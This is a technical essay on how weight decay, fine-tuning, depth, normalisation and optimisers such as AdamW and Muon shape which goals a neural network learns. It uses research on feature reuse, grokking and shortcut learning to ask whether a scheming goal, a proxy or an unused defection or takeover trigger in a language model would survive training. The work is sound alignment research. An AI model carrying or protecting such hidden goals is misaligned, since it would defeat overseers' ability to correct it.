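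Training on other tasks can also determine which of several solutions a network reaches. Nakhleh and colleagues trained networks to pass through five points on a graph while keeping the squared norm as small as possible. Three random starts gave three different curves, all with the same norm. When they added a second task with random labels, every start gave the same curve for the first task, which joined neighbouring points with straight lines. They prove that, for networks with a single number as input, the smallest-norm solution is almost always unique when there is more than one task, even if the tasks are unrelated. In an experiment with two inputs and 100 extra random tasks, the solutions were again nearly identical.

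This gives Hubinger's low-path-dependence case some support that he doesn't mention. If two goals fit training equally well and each had its own circuit, they might tie, and which one the model learned would then depend on initialisation. If both draw on features with many other uses, those uses can break the tie. But the theorem describes the best possible solution, and it is an open question whether gradient descent always reaches it.

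### Old features and new ones in fine-tuning

Lippl and Lindsey compare training on two tasks together with training on one and then fine-tuning on the other. Most of their theory concerns diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own two weights and the product of those weights is the feature's strength. They pretrain such a network starting from weights near zero, reset the second weight in each pair, and then fine-tune both weights in each pair until the network fits the new task exactly.

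No explicit penalty acts during this process. Many settings of the weights fit the new task, and gradient descent by itself ends at the one that minimises a certain sum over features. Let *u* now be a feature's strength after pretraining and *g* its strength in the new task. If the second weights restart near zero, each feature contributes

*u* × *q*(2*g*/*u*), where *q*(*x*) = 2 − √(4 + *x*²) + *x* arcsinh(*x*/2)

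and arcsinh is a function that grows like a logarithm for large inputs. For *g* = 1, this compares with the group penalty as follows:

| Existing strength *u* | Trained together | Fine-tuned afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 4.19 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 8.62 |

For strong old features, both penalties are close to *g*²/*u*. For features that pretraining hardly used, both grow in proportion to |*g*|, but the fine-tuning penalty multiplies |*g*| by a factor that keeps rising as *u* approaches zero. In this model, fine-tuning therefore favours old features more strongly than joint training does. The last column measures the pull of gradient descent, not a weight norm, so its values can only be meaningfully compared with each other.

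The network therefore tends to use few new features, as with a lasso penalty, but many strong old ones, as with a ridge penalty. Lippl and Lindsey find an exact trade-off, which they call a conservation law. The percentage change in the penalty when *g* rises by 1 per cent and the percentage change when *u* rises by 1 per cent always add up to 1. The first is 1 when the penalty behaves like an absolute value and 2 when it behaves like a square. The second is 0 when pretraining has no influence and −1 when doubling the old strength halves the penalty.

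For instance, with *u* = *g* = 1 under the group penalty, they are 1.71 and −0.71. The law holds for the group penalty and the formula above because doubling both *u* and *g* doubles the penalty. It means a network can't have both the strongest possible preference for old features and the strongest possible preference for few features.

When the old features are moderately weaker than the new task requires, the penalty still depends on pretraining but behaves somewhat like an absolute value. The network then tends to reuse only a small subset of its old features, which Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection. This would produce a crisp goal that has no circuit of its own.

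### Tests of nested feature selection

They tested the theory in teacher-student experiments, in which one network generates the data and another learns it. In the diagonal networks, both the pretraining task and the new task used up to 40 of 1,000 input features. When the two tasks shared 20 or 30 features, fine-tuned networks needed fewer examples than networks trained only on the new task. They also did better than networks that kept their old features fixed and trained only the readout. The fine-tuned networks were therefore reusing old features and adding a few new ones.

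When the new task used only a small subset of the 40 old features, fine-tuning benefited little from that until Lippl and Lindsey shrank all the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning, which put the old features in the intermediate range. ReLU networks benefited without any shrinking. Their neurons can turn slightly towards new directions during fine-tuning, and the theory predicts that this makes the penalty more like an absolute value. Lippl and Lindsey say they saw the ReLU result before they derived this prediction.

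They then pretrained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Shrinking the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy. To find out why, they measured how many dimensions the activations effectively varied along. This number didn't fall after ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the network continued to rely on a broad set of features. It did fall when the weights were shrunk first, and nearly all the remaining dimensions came from pretraining.

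Vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, already showed this pattern without any rescaling, and scaling their weights up or down made them less accurate. This is some reason to expect language models to build crisp goals from existing features, but the evidence is weak because the model had only seven layers and was trained only to distinguish two kinds of photograph. Counting dimensions also can't show which features the readout depends on.

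*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a wider range of starting weights. The conservation law then becomes looser, and the two percentages can add up to anything between 1 and 2. The case that Lippl and Lindsey ruled out, with both preferences at full strength, remains impossible. The extension also adds a new case: when the initial weights or the new readout weights are very large, the penalty behaves like a plain square and pretraining has no influence.

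If the early layers start small relative to the later ones, pretraining leaves weaker early features, and fine-tuning more readily selects among them or learns new ones. Anguita and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with 50 random choices of the two held-out classes and found that fine-tuning worked better when the early blocks of the ResNet started smaller. The ranking of individual settings was not always consistent, and they didn't control how many features the tasks shared.

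For a goal that forms during fine-tuning, the four regimes in their theory have these implications:

| Regime | Diffuse goal on old features | Crisp goal from old features | New dedicated circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong old features, squared penalty | Lowest penalty | Needs data that rules out the other features | No role if old features supply the signal |
| Intermediate, nested selection | Narrows to the best features | Low penalty if a few features suffice | Higher penalty than reuse |
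| No influence of pretraining, absolute-value penalty | No saving from spreading | No advantage over new circuits | Competes on equal terms |
| No influence of pretraining, squared penalty | Shares the signal with new features | Needs data that rules out the other features | Supplies part of the signal |

Learning rates can favour new circuits too. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies fine-tuning with a lower learning rate for the inner layer than for the outer one. New features can then form while the old ones stay essentially unchanged. The new features start out tiny, but large outer weights amplify their gradients, so they develop much faster than the old ones. A dedicated goal circuit can't start growing if all its weights are zero, and this mechanism is one way to avoid that problem.

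### Whether a rival goal disappears

The same regimes determine what happens to a goal's competitors. If one new circuit delivers 10 per cent more signal than another for the same weights, the solution with the smallest absolute-value penalty uses only the stronger circuit. Under a squared penalty with fixed features, the weaker circuit would still supply 45 per cent of the signal.

In between, the rival shrinks gradually. Suppose two old features had the same strength after pretraining, but the rival's carries the target only 80 per cent as strongly. For a total signal of 1, Lippl and Lindsey's fine-tuning formula gives:

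| Strength of both features after pretraining | Rival's share of the signal |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 23% |
| 0.0001 | 10% |

The rival's share approaches zero only as the old features become so weak that they are effectively new. If both features carry the target equally well, the shares stay equal at every strength in the table. A proxy that training never exposes therefore survives in all of these cases, unless it needs its own circuit while the intended goal can reuse one. A scheming goal that reads features for "winning" or "control" is protected in the same way, as long as those features are active when training adjusts the goal.

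### Small weights or small changes

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, but fine-tuning by itself tends to keep them near their pretrained values, because gradient descent starts there and stops once the loss is low. A penalty on the squared changes from those values can approximate this tendency. The two are equivalent in shallow linear models, and Lippl and Lindsey use such a penalty as a heuristic for ReLU networks.

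The two penalties give similar results for building a new goal. Take a neuron whose input weights have length 1 after pretraining, with a new readout that starts at zero. By Lippl and Lindsey's formula for fine-tuning, getting a signal of 1 from it requires squared changes of 0.67, compared with 2.00 for a neuron that starts from nothing. If the neuron also has to turn, so that its new direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the old one, the changes add up to 0.94, so adapting a nearly right feature still requires much less change than building one. Adapting a feature is harder in joint training, because turning the neuron would spoil it for its other uses. This is consistent with their experiments, in which tasks that needed similar but not identical features benefited from fine-tuning, but benefited from joint training only when data was scarce.

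Weight decay and a penalty on changes have opposite effects on an old goal. Suppose pretraining left the model with a readout of weight 0.33 from a proxy, and the readout no longer affects the loss. Removing it lowers the squared norm by 0.11, so weight decay gradually removes it. Under a penalty on changes, removing it adds 0.11 to the penalty, so it stays. The drift from paperclips to staples also depended on weight decay's pull towards zero. Under a penalty on changes, a model that already gets the full signal from paperclips would not drift, because changing its weights would only increase the penalty.

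In a short fine-tuning run, the second description is probably more accurate. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, for example, an unused weight shrinks by about 1 per cent in 10,000 steps. Unused weights shrink more in long reinforcement learning runs or runs with larger learning rates.

The studies of diagonal networks by Lippl and Lindsey and by Anguita and colleagues reset the network's output to zero before fine-tuning, which erases any goal that pretraining had already connected. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, leave the pretrained output in place. In the limit where each feature's two weights are equally large, gradient descent then acts, to a first approximation, as if it minimised a sum with these terms:

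- A new feature adds |*g*|.
- An old feature adds nothing if its effect keeps the sign it had after pretraining, however large the effect becomes.
- An old feature whose effect changes sign adds 2|*g*|.

If a model picked up a mild attraction to flattery in pretraining, fine-tuning could strengthen it without adding to the weight-norm penalty. But turning it into an aversion of strength 1 would add 2 to the penalty, twice as much as a new drive of that strength.

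Nothing in this sum removes old features that the new task doesn't need. Declèves and colleagues show that an explicit absolute-value penalty does remove them, even when it is weaker on old features than on new ones. Without that penalty, removal depends on the data. With enough noise-free examples, the network recovers exactly the right features, because the examples rule out the others. With noisy examples and early stopping, the network is guaranteed to find all the needed features and add no wrong ones, but it may keep unneeded features it inherited. The proofs assume random, uncorrelated inputs, so every unneeded feature eventually causes a visible error, whereas a proxy that agrees with the intended goal on every training example never causes one.

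## How depth, normalisation and the optimiser change the price

The group penalty and the fine-tuning results come from networks that have one hidden layer, or two weights per feature, and are trained with plain gradient descent. A language model has dozens of layers, rescales its activations between them, and is usually trained with AdamW. Each of these differences changes how much a goal adds to the penalty, and some make all goals add the same amount.

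### A new circuit through many layers

Suppose a new circuit runs through *L* layers with one weight in each. Its strength *s* is the product of those weights. For a given product, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights have the same size, *s*^(1/*L*), so

smallest squared norm of a path = *L* × *s*^(2/*L*)

With four layers, a path of strength 1 needs four weights of 1, which add 4 to the sum of squared weights. A path of strength 1/4 needs four weights of about 0.71, which add 2. Four of these weaker paths deliver the same total signal as the single path but add 8, twice as much.

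| Layers | One path of strength 1 | Four separate paths of strength 1/4 | Four inputs that join in the first layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 8 | 22.6 | 6.73 |

The one-layer row is the readout from fixed features, where spreading lowers the penalty most. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) shows that with two layers the penalty reduces to a sum of absolute values, so splitting a path doesn't change it. Copying a neuron made no difference for the same reason. With three or more layers, splitting raises the penalty.

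The last column describes a different kind of spreading, in which four features that all carry the target feed a single neuron and one path continues from there. With four layers this adds 2.83 to the squared norm, less than reading one feature does. If *k* features join in this way, the squared norm falls by a factor of *k*^(1/*L*), so a hundred features divide it by 100 with one layer but only by about 3 with four. Depth therefore favours one circuit over several, but that circuit can still have a diffuse target. Depth disadvantages a goal that needs separate new detectors for, say, roundness and flatness, because those paths can't join until each detector has computed its feature.

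Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, show that the exponent holds beyond single-file paths. If the output of a fully connected ReLU network with *L* layers of weights changes at rate *s* with respect to its input at some point, then by their bound the squared norm must be at least *L* × *s*^(2/*L*), however the neurons are arranged. They average over layers, whereas this calculation adds them up. If the network responds at strength *s* in two independent directions at the same point, the minimum doubles.

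For networks without ReLUs, the smallest norm is exactly *L* times the sum of strength^(2/*L*) over the independent directions in which the network responds. As *L* grows, each term approaches 1, so the penalty comes to depend on the number of directions rather than their strengths. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) credits the fully connected case to Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021). According to *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023), they also examined architectures that restrict which neurons connect. Such restrictions matter here because inputs can join early in a fully connected network (last column of the table), whereas each input in a diagonal network keeps its own path to the end (the column before it).

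Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, found that adding layers without ReLUs to a ReLU network favours functions that vary only within a low-dimensional subspace of the input. A function that varies along only one direction can still depend on several features, because that direction can be the average of round, flat, gold-coloured and shiny.

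### Depth as a barrier between goals

Depth also affects the drift from paperclips to staples. Suppose each goal has its own four-layer circuit, and the two circuits can't share neurons. Either circuit alone adds 4 to the squared weight norm, but when each supplies half the signal, together they add 5.66. Weight decay would have to raise the norm before it could lower it, so a model that starts with the paperclip goal keeps it even if the staple circuit would have a somewhat smaller norm. If the two features feed one shared circuit instead, the halfway point adds only 3.36 and the drift goes ahead.

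Ongie and Parhi prove a general version of this for ReLU networks with more than two layers of weights and at least two inputs and two outputs. In these networks, two functions can each have a penalty of 1 while their average has a penalty greater than 1. This result counts against Hubinger's low-path-dependence case for goals with their own circuits, because the penalty preserves the advantage of whichever circuit forms first.

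A weight-norm penalty can also stop a deep circuit from forming if its weights start too small. Suppose a path has *L* layers, each weight on it has size *w*, and the loss falls at rate *G* as the product of those weights grows. The loss gradient then pushes each weight up by *Gw*^(*L*−1), while a penalty of strength μ pushes it down by μ*w*. The path grows only if *w*^(*L*−2) is larger than μ/*G*. With *L* = 4, μ = 0.001 and *G* = 0.1, each weight has to start above 0.1. With two layers, the condition is just that *G* is larger than μ, so it doesn't depend on the size of the starting weights.

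### Why a readout mostly escapes

A readout from an existing feature adds only one layer, because the weights before it already belong to the world model. Its advantage over a dedicated circuit therefore grows with depth, provided it can deliver its signal directly. If a signal of size *g* has to pass from a feature of amplitude *a* through *m* successive weights that serve only the goal, those weights add at least *m* × (*g*/*a*)^(2/*m*) to the squared weight norm. For *a* = 3 and *g* = 1, that minimum is 0.11 for one weight, 0.67 for two and 2.31 for four.

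Language models make the direct route easy because they have residual connections, which add each block of layers' output to the activations it received instead of replacing them. A feature computed in an early block can therefore remain available to much later ones, including those that determine the next word. Residual connections also shorten new circuits. A computation that needs two hidden neurons in sequence uses about four weights whether the network has ten blocks or a hundred, so the *L* in the formula is the number of layers a circuit uses, not the depth of the network.

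*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) covers residual networks, which Ongie and Parhi's theorems do not, but it uses a different measure. The simple version multiplies the size of each weight by how much the output changes when that weight changes, then adds up the results. If the total is *R*, then by a rough argument one can delete all but about *R*²/ε² of the connections and change the output by at most ε. Jacot also proves results that relate a more complicated version of the measure to the size of the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that approximates the same function.

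Goals score quite differently under this measure. Suppose a goal reads *k* features of amplitude *a*, each through a weight of *g*/(*ka*). The output changes by *a* for each unit of weight, so each readout weight contributes *g*/*k* and together they contribute *g*, regardless of the features' amplitude or number. A new path of strength *s* through *L* layers contributes *L* × *s*, whether or not the network splits it up. Reuse still adds less than a new path, by a factor of about *L*, because the contribution of the weights that produce an existing feature rises only slightly. It rises by half a per cent if the goal uses the feature a tenth as strongly as the world model does.

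Jacot adopted this measure to avoid difficulties with the squared norm in deep networks, so the result is not about weight decay. Jacot also writes that it has yet to be proved that training minimises circuit size. Ignoring constants and logarithms, minimising the measure might yield a circuit of a million gates where a thousand would do, so the guarantee is far too loose to separate an aligned goal from a scheming one.

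### Normalisation

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each list of activations to a standard size. If all the weights that feed into such a layer double, the activations double, and the normalisation cancels the change. Xie and Li (2024), reviewing earlier work in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, note that only the direction of these weights matters. Shrinking them all by the same factor lowers the network's squared norm without changing its behaviour, so their total size doesn't measure how much weight norm any goal in the network requires.

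Decay still affects these weights by changing their effective learning rate. In plain gradient descent, halving their length doubles the gradient. A step of a given size also turns a vector twice as far when the vector is half as long, so each update turns the weights four times as far.

What counts after normalisation is how large a feature is relative to everything else. Suppose a layer has *d* numbers and the normalisation sets the length of the list to √*d*. A feature of amplitude *a* in a list of length *N* comes out with amplitude *a*√*d*/*N*, and reading it at strength *g* adds

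(*gN*)² / (*a*²*d*)

With *d* = 10,000, *N* = 30 and *a* = 3, the amplitude is 10 and a readout of strength 1 adds 0.01 to the squared weight norm. This rises to about 0.04 if every other feature doubles, but stays the same if this feature doubles too.

New features therefore increase the weight norm that old ones need. If a dedicated goal circuit writes a feature of amplitude 3 into this layer, perpendicular to the rest, *N*² rises from 900 to 909. Normalisation then makes every other feature slightly smaller, and their readouts need 1 per cent more squared norm to keep their signals the same. If the squared norms of those readouts total 1,000, the new feature adds 10, not counting its own weights. A goal that reads an existing feature avoids this increase.

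Heavily used features still become large under normalisation, although the earlier reasoning has to change. Suppose several features are active together and feature *i* has *k*ᵢ readouts that each need a fixed strength, as they do when they directly set the probabilities of the next word. Normalisation cancels any scaling applied to all the features, so only their relative sizes matter. The total weight penalty on the readouts is smallest when each feature's amplitude is proportional to *k*ᵢ^(1/4). A feature with 81 uses and one with 10,000 uses therefore have amplitudes in the ratio 3 to 10, the same as without normalisation.

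Decay can still remove an unused trigger for defection, but only in combination with the loss gradient. Decay shrinks used and unused weights by the same factor, and normalisation cancels a common factor. The gradient then rebuilds only the used weights, so the trigger's weights become smaller relative to them.

### AdamW and the largest weight

AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way without noise, the ratio is 1 in absolute value, so the loss moves the weight by the learning rate at every step. Decay shrinks the weight by the learning rate times λ times the weight. The two balance when the weight reaches 1/λ in absolute value.

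Xie and Li prove this for training in which every step uses the whole dataset. Under mild conditions on its settings, if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum of the loss when no weight may exceed 1/λ in absolute value. At a decay strength of λ = 0.1, this limit is 10.

In a test on a two-layer transformer trained on a small collection of English text, the largest weight settled near or below the cap when the settings met the required conditions. The cap was 1 for a decay strength of 1, and 0.5 for a decay strength of 2. With the common default settings, which don't meet those conditions, the largest weight went above the cap.

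A cap on the weights works very differently from a penalty on their sum of squares. In the gold-coin example, the weights of the crisp goal, the diffuse goal and the dedicated coin detector are all far below the cap of 10, so the cap doesn't favour any of them. It forces a goal to spread across features only when the goal needs a strong signal from weak ones. For example, a feature of amplitude 0.05 would need a weight of 20 to deliver a signal of 1, so the network would have to use at least two such features.

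The cap also applies to individual weights, and a feature's direction usually involves many of them. A readout of length 0.33 has weights of 0.0033 if it is spread evenly over 10,000 neurons, but a single weight of 0.33 if it uses only one neuron. A crisp goal can therefore have tiny weights if its one feature is spread over many neurons.

Language models train on only part of the dataset at each step, which makes their gradients noisy, and Xie and Li think weights are unlikely to reach the cap when this noise is large. A short calculation suggests that noisy AdamW instead behaves much like a squared penalty with a different strength for each weight. Let *r* be the typical size of a weight's gradient, noise included. If *r* is much larger than the average gradient, the weight settles where the average gradient balances λ*r* times the weight, as it would under a squared penalty of strength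 λ*r* on that weight.

For a readout, *r* is proportional to the feature's amplitude, as the gradient is. In the earlier example, the intended feature has amplitude 1 and the proxy has amplitude 3. If each has its own neuron, AdamW's uneven penalty strengths make both weights 0.25, so the proxy supplies 75 per cent of the signal, compared with 90 per cent under the plain penalty. Noise-free AdamW gives the same split if both weights start at zero, because they grow at the same rate. This is consistent with a result that Xie and Li cite from earlier work on linear regression, where adaptive optimisers can reach solutions whose weights all have the same size. With *k* equally strong features, the penalty on the readout still falls in proportion to 1/*k*.

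AdamW also penalises weights that rarely matter less heavily than the plain penalty does. If a feature is active in one example out of 10,000, the average gradient on its readout is 10,000 times smaller than if it were always active, but *r* is only about 100 times smaller. The rare readout is therefore about 100 times better protected than under the plain penalty. That could help a goal that applies only in unusual situations, provided those situations occur in training. It doesn't help a takeover trigger that never affects the loss. Xie and Li prove that, at convergence, each weight is proportional to its average update from the loss, which is zero for such a trigger.

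### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon is a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches inputs by different factors along independent directions. To compute a step, Muon takes a running average of the matrix's gradients and sets all the nonzero stretching factors of that average to 1. The weights therefore move as far along directions with a small gradient as along those with a large one.

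Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that Muon with separate weight decay also works under a cap, here on a weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The cap is again 1/λ. Weights that start outside the cap approach it exponentially fast, and once inside they stay there. The implied penalty is zero inside the cap and infinite outside it.

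Suppose a matrix already stretches one direction by a factor of 8. A goal then adds a readout with a weight of 0.33 that connects an unused input direction to an unused output direction. The squared norm rises by 0.11, but the spectral norm is still 8. A dedicated circuit can likewise span several matrices without raising any of their spectral norms. The cap on the spectral norm therefore gives existing features no advantage over new ones. If reuse is still favoured under Muon, there must be another reason, perhaps that an existing feature gives its readout a gradient from the first step.

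Spreading a goal across several features can still help it stay under the cap. Reading *k* perpendicular features into one output takes a readout of length *g*/(*a*√*k*), which is also the spectral norm when there is only one output. The split between proxy and intended feature also returns to 90 and 10 if the two always appear together and feed one output. The gradient then points along their combined pattern, and so does Muon's step, whichever neurons carry the features. As with AdamW, gradient noise could keep the weights well inside the cap, where decay would oppose a weakened average step.

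### Which conclusions survive

| Earlier conclusion | Depth | Normalisation | AdamW | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reusing a feature adds less than building a circuit | Yes, by a wider margin | Yes, since new features dilute old ones | With noisy gradients; the cap alone is neutral | The cap is neutral |
| Spreading a readout over features that appear together lowers the penalty | Yes, but less on long paths | Yes | With noisy gradients, or if the cap binds | If the cap binds |
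| Stronger features supply more of the signal | Yes, if they share a circuit | Yes, in relative terms | Yes, but less unequally | Yes |
| A goal can drift gradually to a cheaper one | Only if the two share a circuit | Yes, in relative terms | With noisy gradients | Not from the cap alone |
| Weights that never affect the loss fade | Yes | Yes, relative to the others | Yes | Yes |

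## What small networks do when solutions compete under weight decay

Experiments on small networks can test some of these calculations of where a weight penalty should push a network. Researchers give a network a task with several known solutions that all fit the training data, then measure which one it learns. These solutions are ways of computing an answer rather than goals, but they compete for weights under the same kind of penalty.

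### Memorising or learning the rule

Some networks fit their training data perfectly but fail on new examples, then get the new examples right after much more training. Researchers call this grokking and often study it with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trains on some of them.

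*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises the training sums and one that implements the general rule. A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit (the score a network gives to an answer) it produces for a given parameter norm (the square root of the squared weight norm). Once a network gets every training example right, larger logits still lower the loss by making the network more confident, but they need larger weights, which weight decay opposes. The more efficient circuit therefore ends up stronger.

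A memorising circuit needs extra weight for each new example, while the general circuit already gives the right answer with the weights it has. Similarly, a goal that reuses a model's existing features needs less added weight than one that requires new features.

To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared them with networks whose logits came almost entirely from the general rule. For a fixed logit, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while those using the general rule didn't. Results varied a lot between random starts, and some memorising networks were more efficient than those using the general rule.

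The delay occurs because the general circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, the delay disappeared when both developed at the same speed. When the general circuit was the less efficient one, it never took over.

### The critical dataset size

If memorising requires a larger weight norm as the dataset grows and the rule doesn't, the two should be equally efficient at some dataset size. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size and used it to predict two effects they hadn't seen reported before.

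The first is ungrokking. They took networks that had learned the rule from all 12,769 sums and continued training them on only a small subset. With a small enough subset, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. With subsets of about 800 to 1,000 sums, some networks ended with around 70 per cent accuracy on the other sums. As the theory predicts, the final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, because a stronger penalty doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Ungrokking also occurred in many of the nine other tasks they tried.

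The second is semi-grokking, in which a network trained from scratch on a dataset near the critical size ends up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums, at least six ended this way, and one of these reached 83 per cent accuracy on new sums. Many others paused at partial accuracy. One run stayed near 55 per cent for ten million passes through the data, then rose to 100 per cent as its parameter norm suddenly dropped.

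Networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70 per cent accuracy, while ungrokking networks kept that accuracy with about 1,000. This effect of the starting point is some evidence against Hubinger's low-path-dependence case, even for a task this simple.

Varma and colleagues also prove when a less efficient circuit should survive. In their model, a circuit of strength *w* has norm *w*^(1/κ) × *P*, where *P* is its norm at strength 1 and κ plays the role of depth. If all circuits give the same answers in training and κ is below 2, each gets a strength proportional to *P*^(−2κ/(2−κ)). At κ = 2 or more, only the most efficient survives. If one circuit needs twice the norm of the other:

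| κ | Share of the more efficient circuit |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 89% |
| 1.5 | 98% |
| 2 or more | 100% |

The first row is the squared-amplitude rule for readouts, since halving the norm has the same effect as doubling the amplitude. The experiments look more like the first three rows than the last. At the end of the ungrokking runs, the balance between the circuits shifted smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. This is surprising because depth in a transformer should leave only one of two separate circuits. The two circuits may share some weights, a case the theorem doesn't cover. If goals compete in the same way, a goal that needs more weight could keep some influence.

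### Cleaning up

Neel Nanda and colleagues, who worked out how the general circuit does modular addition, also described a late clean-up phase in which the network removes its remaining memorisation. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, the network had memorised its training sums by step 200, when its norm was largest. Accuracy on new sums was good by step 6,000. After step 4,000 the memorising circuit no longer contributed to correct answers, but the loss on new sums was still falling. Varma and colleagues think the network was removing the wrong answers that this circuit still gave on new sums. Their measures tend to underestimate the memorising circuit, so these timings are rough.

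Clean-up supports the claim that decay removes weights the loss no longer maintains. However, it came after the network had built a better way to get the same answers. A schemer's hidden goal would similarly keep its weights until something else produced the good behaviour. The decay was also strong, shrinking each weight by 0.1 per cent per step, about 33 times the rate in the earlier language-model example.

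Weight decay can't be the whole explanation of grokking, because networks sometimes grok without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own. Other researchers have pointed to sudden spikes in the loss or to very large initial weights. But the efficiency account predicted ungrokking before anyone had observed it. It also fits a result by Singh and colleagues on transformers that can either learn from examples in their input or store the answers in their weights. Without decay, stored answers eventually replaced learning from the input, while with decay that learning remained strong.

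When applied to goals, these experiments are most relevant to whether a model learns one general goal or a long list of memorised responses. With enough varied data, weight decay should favour the general goal. The experiments are much less informative about which general goal the model will learn. An aligned goal, an undetected proxy and a scheming goal can all cover new training examples without extra weights, so the weight penalty on each doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

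### Why a network would use every frequency

The general circuit for modular addition turns numbers into rotations. On a clock with *p* hours, a circuit with frequency *k* gives answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. Any single frequency is enough to get every sum right. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, nevertheless prove that the best network uses all of them.

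"Best" here means the largest margin for a given norm. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, on the example where this gap is smallest. When the penalty is very weak, the solutions that minimise loss plus penalty approach the largest possible margin. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons that square their inputs, trained on every possible sum.

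The theorem also uses an unusual norm, which adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. In these networks, doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, so the cube of its weight vector's length measures its strength, and splitting the neuron into weaker copies leaves the total unchanged. Under the squared norm, four copies with a quarter of the strength would add 1.59 times as much as the original, so the theorem doesn't describe ordinary weight decay in these networks. In ReLU networks, however, splitting leaves the squared norm unchanged. Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with that penalty on a 71-hour clock, and its neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

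The reason for using every frequency becomes clear from the scores of wrong answers. With one frequency on a 71-hour clock, the best wrong answer scores 0.996, almost as much as the right one. With all 35 frequencies in equal shares, every wrong answer scores −0.014. Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that memorises each sum with two neurons of its own. From their formulas, one can work out the smallest sum of cubes that gives each solution a margin of 1:

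| Solution | Sum of cubes |
| --- | --- |
| One frequency | 562,000 |
| All 35 frequencies | 2,170 |
| Lookup table for all 5,041 sums | 13,100 |
| Lookup table for 500 sums | 1,300 |

The lookup table has the smaller total up to about 830 sums, which is the critical dataset size in this example. A cleverer way of memorising might change that size.

The frequencies complement each other, because a wrong answer that scores well on one frequency scores badly on others. Spreading across them therefore differs from the spreading that lowers the penalty on a diffuse goal, which relies on redundant features. A goal could also spread across features that complement each other. For example, "round" excludes gold bars, "flat" excludes gold balls and "gold-coloured" excludes silver coins, so a goal that has to tell coins from all of these may need all three features, even under a penalty that doesn't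 reward redundancy.

The best network does not always use everything available. In a second task, where the answer depends on only some of the inputs, Morwani and colleagues prove that the best network gives those inputs equal weight and ignores the rest. They also extend their result from clock addition to other algebraic operations, some of which need only a subset of the available features. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) shows that the best network still uses every frequency when adding more than two numbers, given a similar norm and enough neurons.

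Trained networks can stop well short of this optimum. The transformers in the grokking experiments use only a few frequencies, usually those that were strongest at random initialization. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a two-layer network that learns frequencies one at a time, and in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) the average margin grows as networks learn more of them. A feature that is strong early can therefore end up in the solution even if others would have worked equally well. This gives some support to the idea that goals form around a model's strongest features, although a randomly initialized network is very different from a pretrained world model.

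### Shortcuts that win against a perfect feature

In modular addition, the solution that decay favours usually also works on new data. In image classification, decay can favour a solution that fails on new data. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur study tasks in which an object's shape always determines the right label, while the background is only correlated with the label. A classifier could ignore the background without making any mistakes.

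If shape is a single clean feature, the smallest-norm classifier ignores the background, for the same reason that a clean counterexample removed the proxy from the earlier blend. But shape in real images isn't a single number. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted classifiers to many weak image features, the required norm grew with the number of images, probably because larger datasets contain harder cases. Sorting most images by background and using shape only for the exceptions can then take less norm than using shape for all of them.

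Let *r* be the norm needed to classify the exceptions by shape, divided by the norm needed to classify every image by shape. If the background is +1 or −1 and every example needs a margin of 1, the weight on the background is roughly between

1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1

At *r* = 0.01, that weight is at least 0.8. Changing the background of an image with a margin of 1 then lowers its margin to −0.6 or less, so the classifier mislabels it. At *r* = 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25, and the classifier still labels the image correctly after the same change.

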